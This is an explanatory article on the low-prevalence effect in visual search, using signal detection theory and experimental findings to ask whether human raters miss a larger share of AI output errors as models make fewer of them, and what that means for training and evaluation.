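# The low-prevalence effect and whether raters miss more mistakes as AI models make fewer

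## Checking for rare errors: prevalence, misses and the decision criterion

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when those targets are rarer. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. Psychologists have studied the effect mostly through visual search, in which an observer looks for a target among distractors, such as a letter T among many Ls, a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase or a tumour in a mammogram. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that prevalence is well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, compared with the 50% normally used in laboratory tasks. They also report that miss rates can climb from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters lower prevalence and change nothing else.

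People who check the outputs of AI models do a similar job. A rater reads an answer, a summary or a piece of code and judges whether it is acceptable. Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate models, and businesses use them to decide which outputs to act on. The rater's targets are the wrong outputs. As models make fewer errors, these targets become rarer, and raters may miss a larger share of them.

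### A rater with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 outputs, 200 of which are wrong. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Rejecting a correct output is a false alarm. Psychologists call approving a correct output a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a target is there. That name is confusing when applied to raters, so "correct approval" is the better term for them.

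| 200 wrong outputs in 1,000 | Rater rejects | Rater approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 168 hits | 32 misses | 200 |
| Correct output | 128 false alarms | 672 correct approvals | 800 |

The hit rate is 168/200, or 84%, so the miss rate is 16%. The false-alarm rate, calculated over the 800 correct outputs, is also 16%. Now a better model replaces the old one, and only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong.

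| 10 wrong outputs in 1,000 | Rater rejects | Rater approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 7 hits | 3 misses | 10 |
| Correct output | 69 false alarms | 921 correct approvals | 990 |

These counts are illustrative, not real data, but they follow the usual pattern in search experiments, where low prevalence tends to reduce both hits and false alarms. The miss rate has risen from 16% to 30%, yet overall accuracy has improved from 84% to about 93% because nearly all outputs are now correct. A rater who approved everything without reading it would score 99%, so percentage correct is nearly useless as a measure of checking when errors are rare.

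### The miss rate and the number of wrong outputs approved

"Will raters approve more wrong outputs?" can mean two things. In the example the miss rate nearly doubled while the number of wrong outputs approved fell from 32 per 1,000 to 3. The two quantities are linked:

wrong outputs approved per 1,000 = 1,000 × prevalence × miss rate

The number of wrong outputs approved rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than prevalence shrinks. That cannot happen here when prevalence falls from 20% to 1%, because even a rater who approves everything lets through only 10 wrong outputs per 1,000, fewer than the original 32. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in the best-known search experiment, from 2005, the miss rate rose four-fold when prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Targets missed per 1,000 bags would therefore still drop to about a twelfth of the earlier number. An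 increase is more feasible when prevalence falls by less. If a model's error rate halves from 4% to 2% while the miss rate goes from 16% to 35%, the number approved rises slightly, from 6.4 to 7 per 1,000.

Someone who uses the approved outputs will care mainly about the number of missed errors. The miss rate matters more to someone deciding how much to rely on the check, for instance because a few of the remaining errors would be very harmful. In the example, the rater removes 84% of the errors from the first stream and 70% from the second.

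Both quantities matter when raters' approvals are used to train a model. In a common method, approved outputs earn a reward, which makes similar outputs more likely in future, so a missed error is treated as a good example. The improved model in the illustration produces fewer missed errors, but it earns a reward for 30% of its errors, compared with 16% for the old model, so training discourages the remaining errors less strongly. If raters tend to miss the same kind of error each time, training may discourage that kind even less. False alarms can also mislead an evaluator. Of the rater's 76 rejections in the second stream, 69 are of correct outputs, so an evaluator who took the rejection rate for the error rate would report 7.6% for a model that errs 1% of the time.

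### Evidence and the cut-off

Psychologists describe what has changed in the rater using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on uncertain evidence. Each output gives the rater some evidence that it is wrong. On a scale of the strength of that evidence, correct outputs form one bell-shaped distribution and wrong outputs form another, further up the scale. The two overlap because a correct answer may look suspicious if it contains an unfamiliar fact, and a wrong one may read smoothly. The rater rejects every output whose evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion. The hit rate is the proportion of wrong outputs above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of correct outputs above it. Because the distributions overlap, a rater who lowers the cut-off to catch more errors also rejects more correct work.

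Prevalence determines how many outputs come from each distribution, but it does not change the distributions themselves. A rater who kept the same cut-off and skill would miss 16% of errors whether 200 outputs were wrong or 10. If the miss rate rises as errors become rarer, something about the rater or the errors must also have changed.

Two measures describe the rater. The formulas, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give them, are:

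d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, so a d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the means. A positive c is conservative, meaning that the rater wants more evidence before rejecting an output, and a negative c is liberal. Some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meanings of positive and negative values.

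For the stream with 200 wrong outputs, d′ = 0.99 − (−0.99) = 1.98, and c = −½ (0.99 − 0.99) = 0. With 10 wrong outputs, the hit rate of 0.70 and the false-alarm rate of 0.07 give d′ = 0.52 − (−1.48) = 2.00 and c = −½ (0.52 − 1.48) = 0.48. The rater discriminates as well as before but has moved the cut-off up by about half a standard deviation. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the cut-off is below the midpoint, and a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 give a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. A rater with those rates would miss fewer than 7% of wrong outputs and reject nearly a third of the correct ones. The best cut-off depends on prevalence and on how serious each kind of mistake is.

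### Three causes of the same rise in misses

Quite different failures can produce a 30% miss rate. The table shows the effect of each cause separately, starting from the original rater, for a stream with 990 correct outputs.

| Cause | Miss rate | False alarms among 990 correct outputs | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 16% | 158 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Higher cut-off | 30% | 69 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Weaker discrimination | 30% | 297 | 1.0 | 0 |
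| Shorter search | 30% | 132 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

A higher cut-off lowers both hits and false alarms. When raters discriminate less well, because they are tired or the errors have become subtler, the two distributions move closer together. If the cut-off stays midway between them, hits fall and false alarms rise. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) use this contrast in *Beyond detection rate* to argue that a falling detection rate alone cannot support a claim that attention has failed.

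Shorter search affects both d′ and c. Models of visual search include a quitting threshold. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious, 2022) describes it as the point at which an observer who has found nothing answers "absent". Imagine a rater checking reports of 60 claims each, where a wrong report contains a single false claim. If the rater stops after 50 claims, they never see one error in six, and their hit rate drops from 84% to 70%. False alarms fall by roughly the same factor, because the rater can't wrongly flag claims they haven't read. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a somewhat conservative c, although the rater judges each claim exactly as before. Reading times help distinguish this case from the others. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) treats shorter searches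 on target-absent trials as the sign of a lower quitting threshold.

The right remedy for missed errors depends on why raters miss them. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their response bias changes, and that remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity. Telling raters to reject more readily can counteract a raised cut-off. It does little if they have stopped reading to the end, and it only adds false alarms if the errors have become too subtle to see.

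### Where the measures break down

Rare errors also make the measures less reliable. Three misses in ten wrong outputs is a miss rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the rater had caught all ten, the z-score of the hit rate would be infinite and d′ undefined. One standard correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct outputs, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11. This allows d′ to be calculated, but it adds no information about the rater.

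The false-alarm rate also has no room to fall if a rater hardly ever rejects correct outputs. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a more conservative criterion then looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. In the four experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, for example, rarer targets brought more misses but no change in false alarms, which numbered only 1.3 to 6.4 per session. The study lists a floor effect among the possible explanations, but describes a mild one as unlikely to hide the change entirely.

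d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and an analyst cannot test this assumption from approve-or-reject judgments. The assumption is doubtful for AI outputs because some errors are glaring and others nearly invisible, so the distribution for wrong outputs may well be wider than the one for correct outputs. In that case, d′ would change even when only the criterion had moved. If raters give graded judgments, say from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct", an analyst can estimate the two widths, because each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion with its own pair of rates.

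### How rare wrong outputs have become

Error rates of a few per cent are now realistic on some tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Every question had produced a wrong answer from at least one model while the test was being built, but the five best models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. That is roughly 20 to 40 wrong outputs per 1,000, compared with 313 for the weakest model. A rater who moved from the weakest model to the strongest would see the prevalence of errors fall about fourteenfold on the same questions.

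The rater could not easily predict where the remaining errors lie. The questions come in families of four close variants. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failures had them on only one variant, and the other three were answered correctly every time. Human answers are not a safe standard to check against either, since people working with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right. Suppose such a person checked the best model by solving each question and comparing answers. If the two erred independently, they would disagree on about 110 of every 1,000 questions, and about 90 of those disagreements would be the person's own mistakes.

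Laboratory experiments on prevalence change only how often targets appear, whereas a better model also changes the kinds of errors raters have to find. In 40% of the failed cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which a quick check would miss. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and people did relatively well on visual questions. The errors a stronger model still makes could therefore be harder or easier to spot than a weaker model's, depending on the task, so a change in raters' miss rate between two models is not by itself evidence of a low-prevalence effect.

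## The view that rarity itself makes people miss more

In the best-known search experiment on rarity, *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a tool among pictures of other objects, in displays somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, so the extra misses seem to come from rarity itself.

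Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner attributed the result to people ending their searches too early. After a long run of displays with no tool, people answer "absent" faster and faster, until they spend less time on a display than they would typically need to find a tool. Other laboratories soon found the same rise in misses with very different material. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) list replications ranging from searches for a horizontal line among vertical ones to searches for weapons in images of packed bags.

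### Two thresholds

Early stopping is only half of the account that most researchers now start from. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, describe a search as a series of small decisions:

1. The observer attends to one item in the display.
2. If the evidence that this item is the target exceeds an identification threshold, the observer answers "present" and the search ends.
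3. If it does not, and the search has already reached the quitting threshold, the observer answers "absent".
4. Otherwise the observer moves to another item and decides again.

When targets are rare, people demand more evidence at step 2 and give up sooner at step 3. They can therefore miss a target either by never reaching it or by reaching it and rejecting it:

hit rate = share of targets inspected × share of inspected targets accepted

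Suppose an observer inspects 95% of targets when they are common and correctly identifies 95% of those, missing about 10% overall. If rarity lowers the two figures to 85% and 82%, the miss rate rises to about 30%. Either change alone would raise it only to about 20%, so two modest changes can together have a large effect.

Wolfe and Van Wert's first experiment tested whether the prevalence effect arises only because people rush whichever answer is common. If so, people should answer "present" faster when targets are very common. They did not do so in a simulated baggage search at 98% prevalence. Instead, they gave more false alarms and took much longer to give the rare "absent" answers. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell gradually over 1,000 displays. The criterion shifted with prevalence, and people took longer to answer "absent" when targets were more common, but d′ and the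 time they took to find a target stayed level. A single criterion for the whole display does not easily explain this pattern, because it would not make people search empty displays for longer when targets are common.

Quitting thresholds also depend on how quickly people find targets. In a 2022 study, Becker and colleagues added a target to the display partway through a search to control how long it took to find. When people found targets early, they gave up on empty displays more than three seconds sooner, or about 25% faster, than in an ordinary version of the task. Prevalence is therefore only one of the factors that affect when people stop searching.

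### Sixty-two comparisons

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues is the best summary of the evidence. It pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence (1% to 30%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means people were more conservative when targets were rare. g is measured in standard deviations between people, not in the units of c. If criteria are normally distributed, the average person looking for rare targets was more conservative than about 96% of people looking for common ones. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, and the interval from −0.11 to 0.37 includes zero.

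Stable sensitivity is the strongest sign that people keep their skill and change how they use it. It is slightly at odds with early quitting, though, which lowers d′ as well as raising c. A small drop in sensitivity would appear here as a positive g, and the interval includes small positive values. Guessing could also mask a drop. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* distinguishes judgments about an item from guesses about a whole display, in which an unsure observer answers "present" because targets have been common. These guesses add hits and false alarms at medium prevalence and mostly disappear when targets are rare, which can look like a change of criterion in the statistics.

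The shift grew by 0.054 for each percentage point of difference between the two prevalence levels. It did not differ reliably between kinds of image, between novices and professionals, or between tasks with and without time limits, so it is unlikely to depend on the details of one display. Feedback after every answer made it larger.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small, imprecise studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which is what selective publication would produce. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the tasks are a likelier cause. They also point out that their prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall, lies wholly below zero. But it runs from −3.50 to −0.10, so a new task could show a very large shift or almost none. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying effects because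 the original publications reported too little data.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, with few below 1% or above 10%. Every comparison was with a medium level of about 50%, so the analysis does not directly show what happens when prevalence falls from one low level to another, as it does when a good model gets better. On the linear slope, a fall from 4% to 2% would increase the shift by only about 0.1. Mitroff and Biggs found a different curve in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), where detection followed the logarithm of a target's frequency, so that each halving lowered detection by about the same number of percentage points. On that curve, a fall from 4% to 2% would lower detection as much as a fall from 50% to 25%.

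Their data came from people playing a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. But the rarest items were different objects from the common ones, and players had little practice recognising them, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the gap. The choice between the two curves matters for raters because the linear slope gives little reason to expect the miss rate to double when a model's error rate halves.

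### Hasty key presses

In an early challenge to this view, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) proposed that observers often see the rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. Twenty people looked for a tool among 3 to 18 greyscale objects, at prevalences of 50%, 10% and 2%. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer.

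| Miss rate at each prevalence | 50% | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Correction possible, before corrections | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Correction possible, after corrections | 4% | 10% | 10% |

At 2% prevalence, people with the correction key initially missed 27% of targets but corrected more than 60% of those misses, which lowered their miss rate by 17 percentage points. Misses made up 94% of their corrections. Response times also suggest that people knew they had made a mistake. Those without a correction key slowed down by about 160 milliseconds just after missing a rare target, although nobody had told them that they were wrong.

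When people could correct themselves, their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer, so Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence then has no effect is stronger than their data support. The group had only ten people, each of whom saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition, so a real rise of that size could easily fail to reach significance. People without the correction key still missed rare tools three times as often as common ones, even though the screen announced the prevalence before each set of displays and the instructions warned against falling into an automatic "absent" response.

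Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). They let people correct their answers while searching realistic images of packed bags, and people still missed more targets when targets were rare. A plausible reason for the difference is that people notice a tool on a white background as soon as they look at it, but may never recognise a weapon under other objects, so they have no reason to correct their answer.

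Slowing people down does not cure the effect either, though it should if they missed rare targets simply because they rushed. Wolfe and his colleagues penalised fast answers in 2007. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forced slowing was one of seven manipulations they tried, and that only a burst of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that people might have waited before starting to search, or been distracted by watching the clock. That is possible, but slips of the finger would still be an explanation mainly for fast searches with easily recognised targets.

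### Targets that people look at and reject

Eye tracking can separate the two ways of missing a target because it records whether the observer ever looked at it. Hout and his colleagues used it in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), alongside experiments that showed items in rapid succession. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes another eye-tracking study, by Godwin and his colleagues, in which people looked for two T-shaped targets among Ls. One target appeared in 45% of displays and the other in 5%, while the remaining half contained no target.

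This design removes the habit of answering "absent", since a target is present half the time, but people still did worse on rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-movement evidence that people often failed to look at the rare target at all and, when they did look at it, were more likely to reject it than they were to reject a common target. They also took longer to reach and identify rare targets.

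Observers seem to miss targets more often because they never look at them than because they look and reject them. Peltier and Becker (2016) found that, at 10% prevalence, observers had never looked at the target in 76% of misses. At that rate, an observer who misses 40 of 100 targets never looks at about 30 of them and looks at but rejects the other 10. The observer therefore rejects about one in seven of the 70 or so targets they look at. A stricter standard for calling something a target is part of the effect, but in that study incomplete search caused about three times as many misses.

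### Searches with no trial to quit

If people miss rare targets mainly because they stop searching too soon, the effect should shrink when they cannot end the search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024). For 24 minutes, people watched letter-like shapes drift across a screen, 24 at a time, and pressed a key whenever they saw the target letter. There were no separate trials and no "absent" key. Another group searched still displays that stayed on screen for six seconds whatever they answered.

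Across the two versions, people found 48.4% of targets when the target was present 40% of the time and 43.5% when it was present 10% of the time. The drop was about the same size for moving and still displays. A second experiment gave people two targets, one four times as common as the other, and they found 41.4% of the common target and 36.8% of the rare one. These differences are small beside those of 2005, but prevalence varied less and nobody received feedback. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley had people watch for a slightly larger circle in a series of displays that changed on their own. People missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes* confirmed the effect with discs of changing contrast, at target probabilities of 25% and 75%.

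Becker and colleagues explain their result with an activation threshold. An observer first takes in the whole scene roughly, and each item stands out to some degree, depending on how conspicuous it is and how much it resembles the target. The observer then examines only the items that stand out enough to pass the threshold. If rarity raises this threshold, people examine fewer items whether or not they can end the trial. In a still display, they also run out of items to examine sooner, which leads them to quit early.

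The experiment shows that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even without an "absent" key to press. It is weaker evidence for the activation threshold, because Becker and colleagues inferred the threshold and did not track anyone's eyes. People took part at home, and some may have "quit" by looking away from the screen. False alarms also did not fall reliably when targets were rarer, even in the still displays, where a false-alarm rate of 18.7% left plenty of room for a drop. That fits poorly with the idea that people missed more targets in this task mainly because they used a stricter standard for identifying each item.

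### Boredom

The newest rival explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop paying attention. Dewis and colleagues had 60 people search for a coloured T among Ls, 27 of them at 10% prevalence and 33 at 50%. After one in four displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. On displays with a target, people at low prevalence reported more mind wandering, and people whose minds had wandered missed more targets. In most of the model comparisons, mind wandering alone predicted accuracy about as well as mind wandering and prevalence together. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity acts largely through mind wandering but probably also directly, as the older account holds.

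Even that conclusion rests on little data. Prompts followed only a quarter of displays, so each person at low prevalence answered about 35 prompts after a display with a target, compared with about 178 at high prevalence. Nobody controlled when people's minds wandered, so a difficult display could have caused both the mind wandering and the miss. People also answered "absent" more slowly when their minds had wandered, whereas rare targets make those answers faster. And lapses of attention should affect two targets in the same session about equally, but people miss the rarer one more often. Mind wandering probably adds to the effect without explaining the faster answers or the difference between targets.

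If boredom explained the misses, rarity would still be the underlying cause, because people would be bored by how seldom targets appear. But the remedy would change, because a bored rater needs shorter sessions or more varied work, and advice to reject more readily would not help much.

### What each mechanism predicts for a long answer

These experiments had people scan displays of pictures and letters, which differs from reading a long answer. A reader usually goes from top to bottom, doesn't know in advance what an error will look like, and may have to look something up before deciding. The mechanisms still imply different results for a rater checking such answers as errors become rarer.

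| Mechanism | What the rater does | Errors the rater misses | Time spent on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter identification | Notices a doubtful claim and lets it pass | Borderline ones, anywhere in the answer | About the same |
| Earlier quitting | Stops reading or checking partway | Those near the end | Shorter |
| Higher activation threshold | Skims, and examines only what stands out | Ordinary-looking ones, anywhere | Shorter |
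| Hasty response | Approves, then realises the mistake | Ones the rater could point out a moment later | Shorter |
| Mind wandering | Reads on without taking the words in | Any kind, in patches | Longer |

Hasty responses are the least likely explanation for misses in long answers. Fleck and Mitroff, whose observers took less than three seconds per display, doubted that slips of the finger explain misses by radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A rater who clicks through one-line outputs is more like the observers in their experiment, and an undo button would be a simple precaution for that kind of work.

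Early quitting should be easier to detect in text than in a picture, because people usually read text in order. If raters stop partway, they will still catch errors in the first paragraphs but miss more in the last. But raters can also quit early by checking fewer facts, even if they read every sentence. The errors they miss would then not depend on position, and would mostly be ones that only a source could reveal, such as a wrong date in a fluent sentence. The 2022 work on quitting suggests that raters who mostly catch glaring errors within seconds may come to treat a few seconds as long enough, just when a better model's remaining errors take longer to find.

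If raters miss mistakes because they need more evidence before calling something a mistake, we could detect this by asking them to rate how suspicious they are instead of only approving or rejecting. They would still rate wrong answers as more doubtful than correct ones, but would approve many of the answers they doubted. Raters who skimmed past the error or weren't paying attention would have no doubt to report.

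The experiments with two targets also suggest that the frequency of each type of error may matter more than the overall error rate. A rater who finds many arithmetic slips could still miss a large share of invented citations if those are rare.

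## The view that accepting more is right when errors are rare

Raters are often unsure about an output, and when nearly all outputs are correct, a doubtful one is probably correct too. Someone who knows that 1 output in 100 is wrong should want stronger evidence before rejecting one than someone who knows that 20 in 100 are. On this view, people who approve more as errors become rarer are following a sound policy, because they make fewer mistakes overall even though they miss a larger share of the errors.

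### The best cut-off

Signal detection theory shows how far the cut-off should move. Suppose an output gives the rater evidence x that it is wrong, where x is its distance in standard deviations above the average correct output. The rater should reject it if approval has the higher expected cost:

p × f_wrong(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × f_correct(x) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the model's error rate, and the two f terms are the heights at x of the bell curves for wrong and correct outputs. If the curves are equally wide and their means are d′ apart, the ratio of f_wrong to f_correct is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting the two sides equal and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off, k:

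k = d′/2 + (1/d′) · ln[((1 − p)/p) · (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the same rule for the criterion c. Their formula has no d′/2 term because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves. The logarithm raises the cut-off as errors become rarer and lowers it as misses become more serious. Dividing by d′ makes the shift larger for raters who discriminate poorly, because they should rely more on the error rate and less on their own impression.

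For a rater with a d′ of 2 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, an error rate of 20% gives k = 1 + ln(4)/2 = 1.69. This k is 0.31 standard deviations below the average wrong output, so 38% of wrong outputs fall below k. The table gives the results for three error rates, all calculated from the formula rather than measured in people.

| Error rate | Best cut-off k | Miss rate | Wrong outputs approved per 1,000 | Correct outputs rejected per 1,000 |
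|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.69 | 38% | 76 | 36 |
| 5% | 2.47 | 68% | 34 | 6 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 9 | 0.5 |

A stricter rater would make more mistakes in total than one who misses 90% of wrong outputs, even though that miss rate looks like negligence. If the rater kept the old cut-off of 1.69 when the error rate fell to 1%, then out of 1,000 outputs they would approve only 4 wrong ones but reject 45 correct ones, making 49 mistakes. The best cut-off would produce fewer than 10.

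The calculation also has an awkward consequence. Someone who approved all 1,000 outputs without reading them would make 10 mistakes, so the ideal rater saves the user about half a mistake per 1,000. If the two kinds of mistake really were equally bad, there would be little reason to employ a rater at all. People usually pay for checking because a missed error costs them much more than an unnecessary rejection. If a miss is ten times as costly, the formula gives these results for the same rater:

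| Error rate | Best cut-off k | Miss rate | Wrong outputs approved per 1,000 | Correct outputs rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 7% | 14 | 235 |
| 5% | 1.32 | 25% | 12 | 89 |
| 1% | 2.15 | 56% | 6 | 16 |

The optimal miss rate still rises eightfold, and at a 1% error rate the rater should let more than half of the errors through. The optimal miss rate depends as much on the rater's skill as on the costs. With equal costs and a 1% error rate, the optimal miss rate is 51% for a rater with a d′ of 3 and practically 100% for a rater with a d′ of 1.

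### When a better model leads to more missed errors

In both tables, fewer wrong outputs get through as the model improves, but this is not true at every error rate. With equal costs, the ideal rater approves 79 wrong outputs per 1,000 when half of all outputs are wrong and 86 when 35% are. Any rater approves more wrong outputs when the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks, and here the miss rate grows by a factor of 1.54 (from 16% to 24%) while the error rate shrinks by a factor of 1.43. When misses are ten times as costly, the number rises over a wider range, from about 8 per 1,000 at an error rate of 50% to about 15 at 15%. At that cost, a rater who expects half of the outputs to be wrong rejects so readily that almost no wrong ones get through, but accepts more readily as the model improves.

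### Why a rejection deserves more doubt

As models improve, a growing share of the outputs that look wrong to a rater are correct. At an error rate of 1%, the rater in the opening example, who also had a d′ of 2, rejected 69 correct outputs and 7 wrong ones. If wrongly accepting an output and wrongly rejecting one are equally bad, about two thirds of that rater's rejections would be right at the best cut-off.

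Physicists recently met this problem when they graded AI agents. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. They first marked several answers by the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as wrong. When the experts who had supplied those problems rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors, and the agent's answer was right in each case. After the corrections, the agent had solved 49 of the 50 problems, so nearly all of its apparent errors had been the experts' mistakes.

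Automatic checkers can have the same weakness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in the programs that grade answers during training, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. Most of these correct responses were rejected because of their language, formatting or notation.

The physicists, however, responded to their doubts by going back to the problems, not by approving the answers. The formula allows only approval or rejection, but many raters can also ask for a second opinion or look something up. The only harm in referring a correct output for another look is that it takes some time, so the cut-off for referral should be lower than for rejection. The physics example therefore supports being slower to reject but gives no reason to stop investigating.

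### What approvals teach a model

The best policy for sorting outputs can be a poor one for training. If every approval earns a reward, the model learns from the difference between raters' approval rates for its correct and wrong outputs. This approval gap equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who approves everything.

| Error rate | Approval gap, equal costs | Approval gap, misses ten times as costly |
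|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.43 |

These figures also come from the formula, with a d′ of 2 and both kinds of mistake counted as equally bad. On average, a correct output receives 0.58 more reward than a wrong one at an error rate of 20%, but only 0.10 more at 1%, so approvals distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones much less well. A rater could keep the gap at its maximum of 0.68 by leaving the cut-off at the midpoint whatever the error rate, but would then reject about 157 correct outputs per 1,000 at an error rate of 1%.

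Even a small approval gap may be enough to improve a model. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a common training method in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical analysis, a positive gap eventually drives the share of wrong answers towards zero, and noise mainly slows this down. A negative gap makes the model worse. They found the same boundary at a gap of zero when they trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards.

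How much a small gap slows training depends on the training method. The one that Rad and colleagues studied divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare rejections more weight. By their formula, the strength of the resulting signal at a 1% error rate is 2.5 for the ideal rater and 2.6 for a rater who kept the cut-off from a 20% error rate, so relaxing the cut-off would barely weaken the signal. But the formula describes an average over many answers, and the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. If the model wrote eight answers per prompt and its errors were independent, the ideal rater would approve all eight about 99% of the time, compared with about two thirds of the time for the stricter rater. Training with the ideal rater would therefore depend on a few rejections, a third of which would be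 mistaken.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that a model can still train well when many wrong answers are approved. In runs where the reward wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, the model's peak score on unit tests was 0.892 when the reward approved 5% of wrong answers and 0.878 when it approved 50%. The study used one random seed and did not test approval rates for wrong answers above 50%. In the two streams with the rarest errors, the ideal rater who counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad approves 68% to 90% of wrong outputs. Random noise also harms a model less than a rater who always misses the same kind of error.

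Rejection rates also become a poor way to compare models. If wrongly accepting an output is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the rater using the best cut-off for each model rejects 2.2% of outputs from a model with a 5% error rate and 0.15% from a model with a 1% error rate. The second model then looks about fifteen times as reliable as the first, although it is only five times as reliable.

### Whether people use the best cut-off

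Most experiments find that people move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. Researchers call this "conservatism", but "under-adjustment" is harder to confuse with a conservative criterion. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, had 319 people judge which of two squares contained more dots. Some displays followed a cue that one side was three times as likely to be right, and others followed a cue that one side would earn three times as many points. By the formula, the criterion should shift equally in both cases.

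| Cue favouring the left side | Median criterion people used | Median best criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Three times the points | 0.19 | 0.69 |

People shifted their criterion by about three quarters of the required amount for likelihood and little more than a quarter for points. However, the cue about likelihood was right only 66% of the time, not the 75% it implied. The best criterion for the true odds would have been about 0.46, so people adjusted too little for the odds the experimenters gave them but slightly too much for the true odds. They received no feedback that could have revealed the difference. This problem does not affect the result for points.

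If raters respond more to how rare errors are than to how bad each kind of mistake is, they will approve too much whenever misses are worse than false alarms. For the rater with a d′ of 2, a 1% error rate and misses ten times as bad as false alarms, the two fractions give a miss rate of about 67%, compared with the ideal 56%. This is a rough extrapolation, since the experiment used odds of 3 to 1 and the example has odds of 99 to 1.

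Researchers disagree about how well people respond to rewards. Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, report that a larger reward for finding a rare target restored detection, and that people maximised their expected reward once the model allowed for how they perceived its value. *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards* (2019) describes criterion shifts that were too small to maximise earnings but could be predicted from subjective values and probabilities. Both results may hold because people can respond sensibly to what a reward is worth to them and still not earn the most money possible. An employer who wants fewer misses would then have to offer a larger bonus than would be enough if people maximised their earnings.

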